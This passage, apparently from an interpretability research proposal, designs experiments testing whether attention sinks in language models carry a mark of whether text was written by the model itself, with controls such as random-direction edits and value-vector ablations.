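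The key results are those in which only the sink changes and the text stays the same. A change in the number of sinks between roles would not be enough to confirm the hypothesis, because the role markers could cause it. Varying the author tests whether sinks differ between the model's own writing and another model's. If the own-text effect is zero, they don't. If there is an effect, the researchers would still have to find the cue in the text, since the act of generation can't have produced the difference.

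The edits need controls because they may damage the model in other ways. When Zhang, Martin and colleagues removed image sinks, attention returned to the main text sink and the output didn't change. But *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that setting the largest coordinate of the sinks' keys to zero lowered performance on two benchmarks in both models tested, which process video and sound as well as text. The experiment should include edits of the same size in random directions, and simple questions about the content of the message. Another edit could set the sink's value vector to zero and leave the keys unchanged. This would separate any label the sink adds from its effect on where attention goes.

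A sink edit that leaves m unchanged is informative only if m responds to a change that does affect the source. The self-index study made such a change by replacing the index coordinates on the tokens of an assistant message with those of the user version. This left only 6% to 26% of the difference in next-token predictions between the two roles, while replacing random directions left 92% to 97%. If the same replacement moves m close to 0 but removing the sink doesn't change m, the mark of authorship doesn't depend on that sink.

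The experiment needs a model that has both a self-index and sinks within its own answers. Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-20b have a self-index, but nobody has reported whether they have secondary sinks, so the first step would be to check. A final condition would compare the keys and values saved during generation with those computed by processing the same tokens again as input. With uncompressed caches and a fixed order of calculation, the sinks should be identical in both cases.
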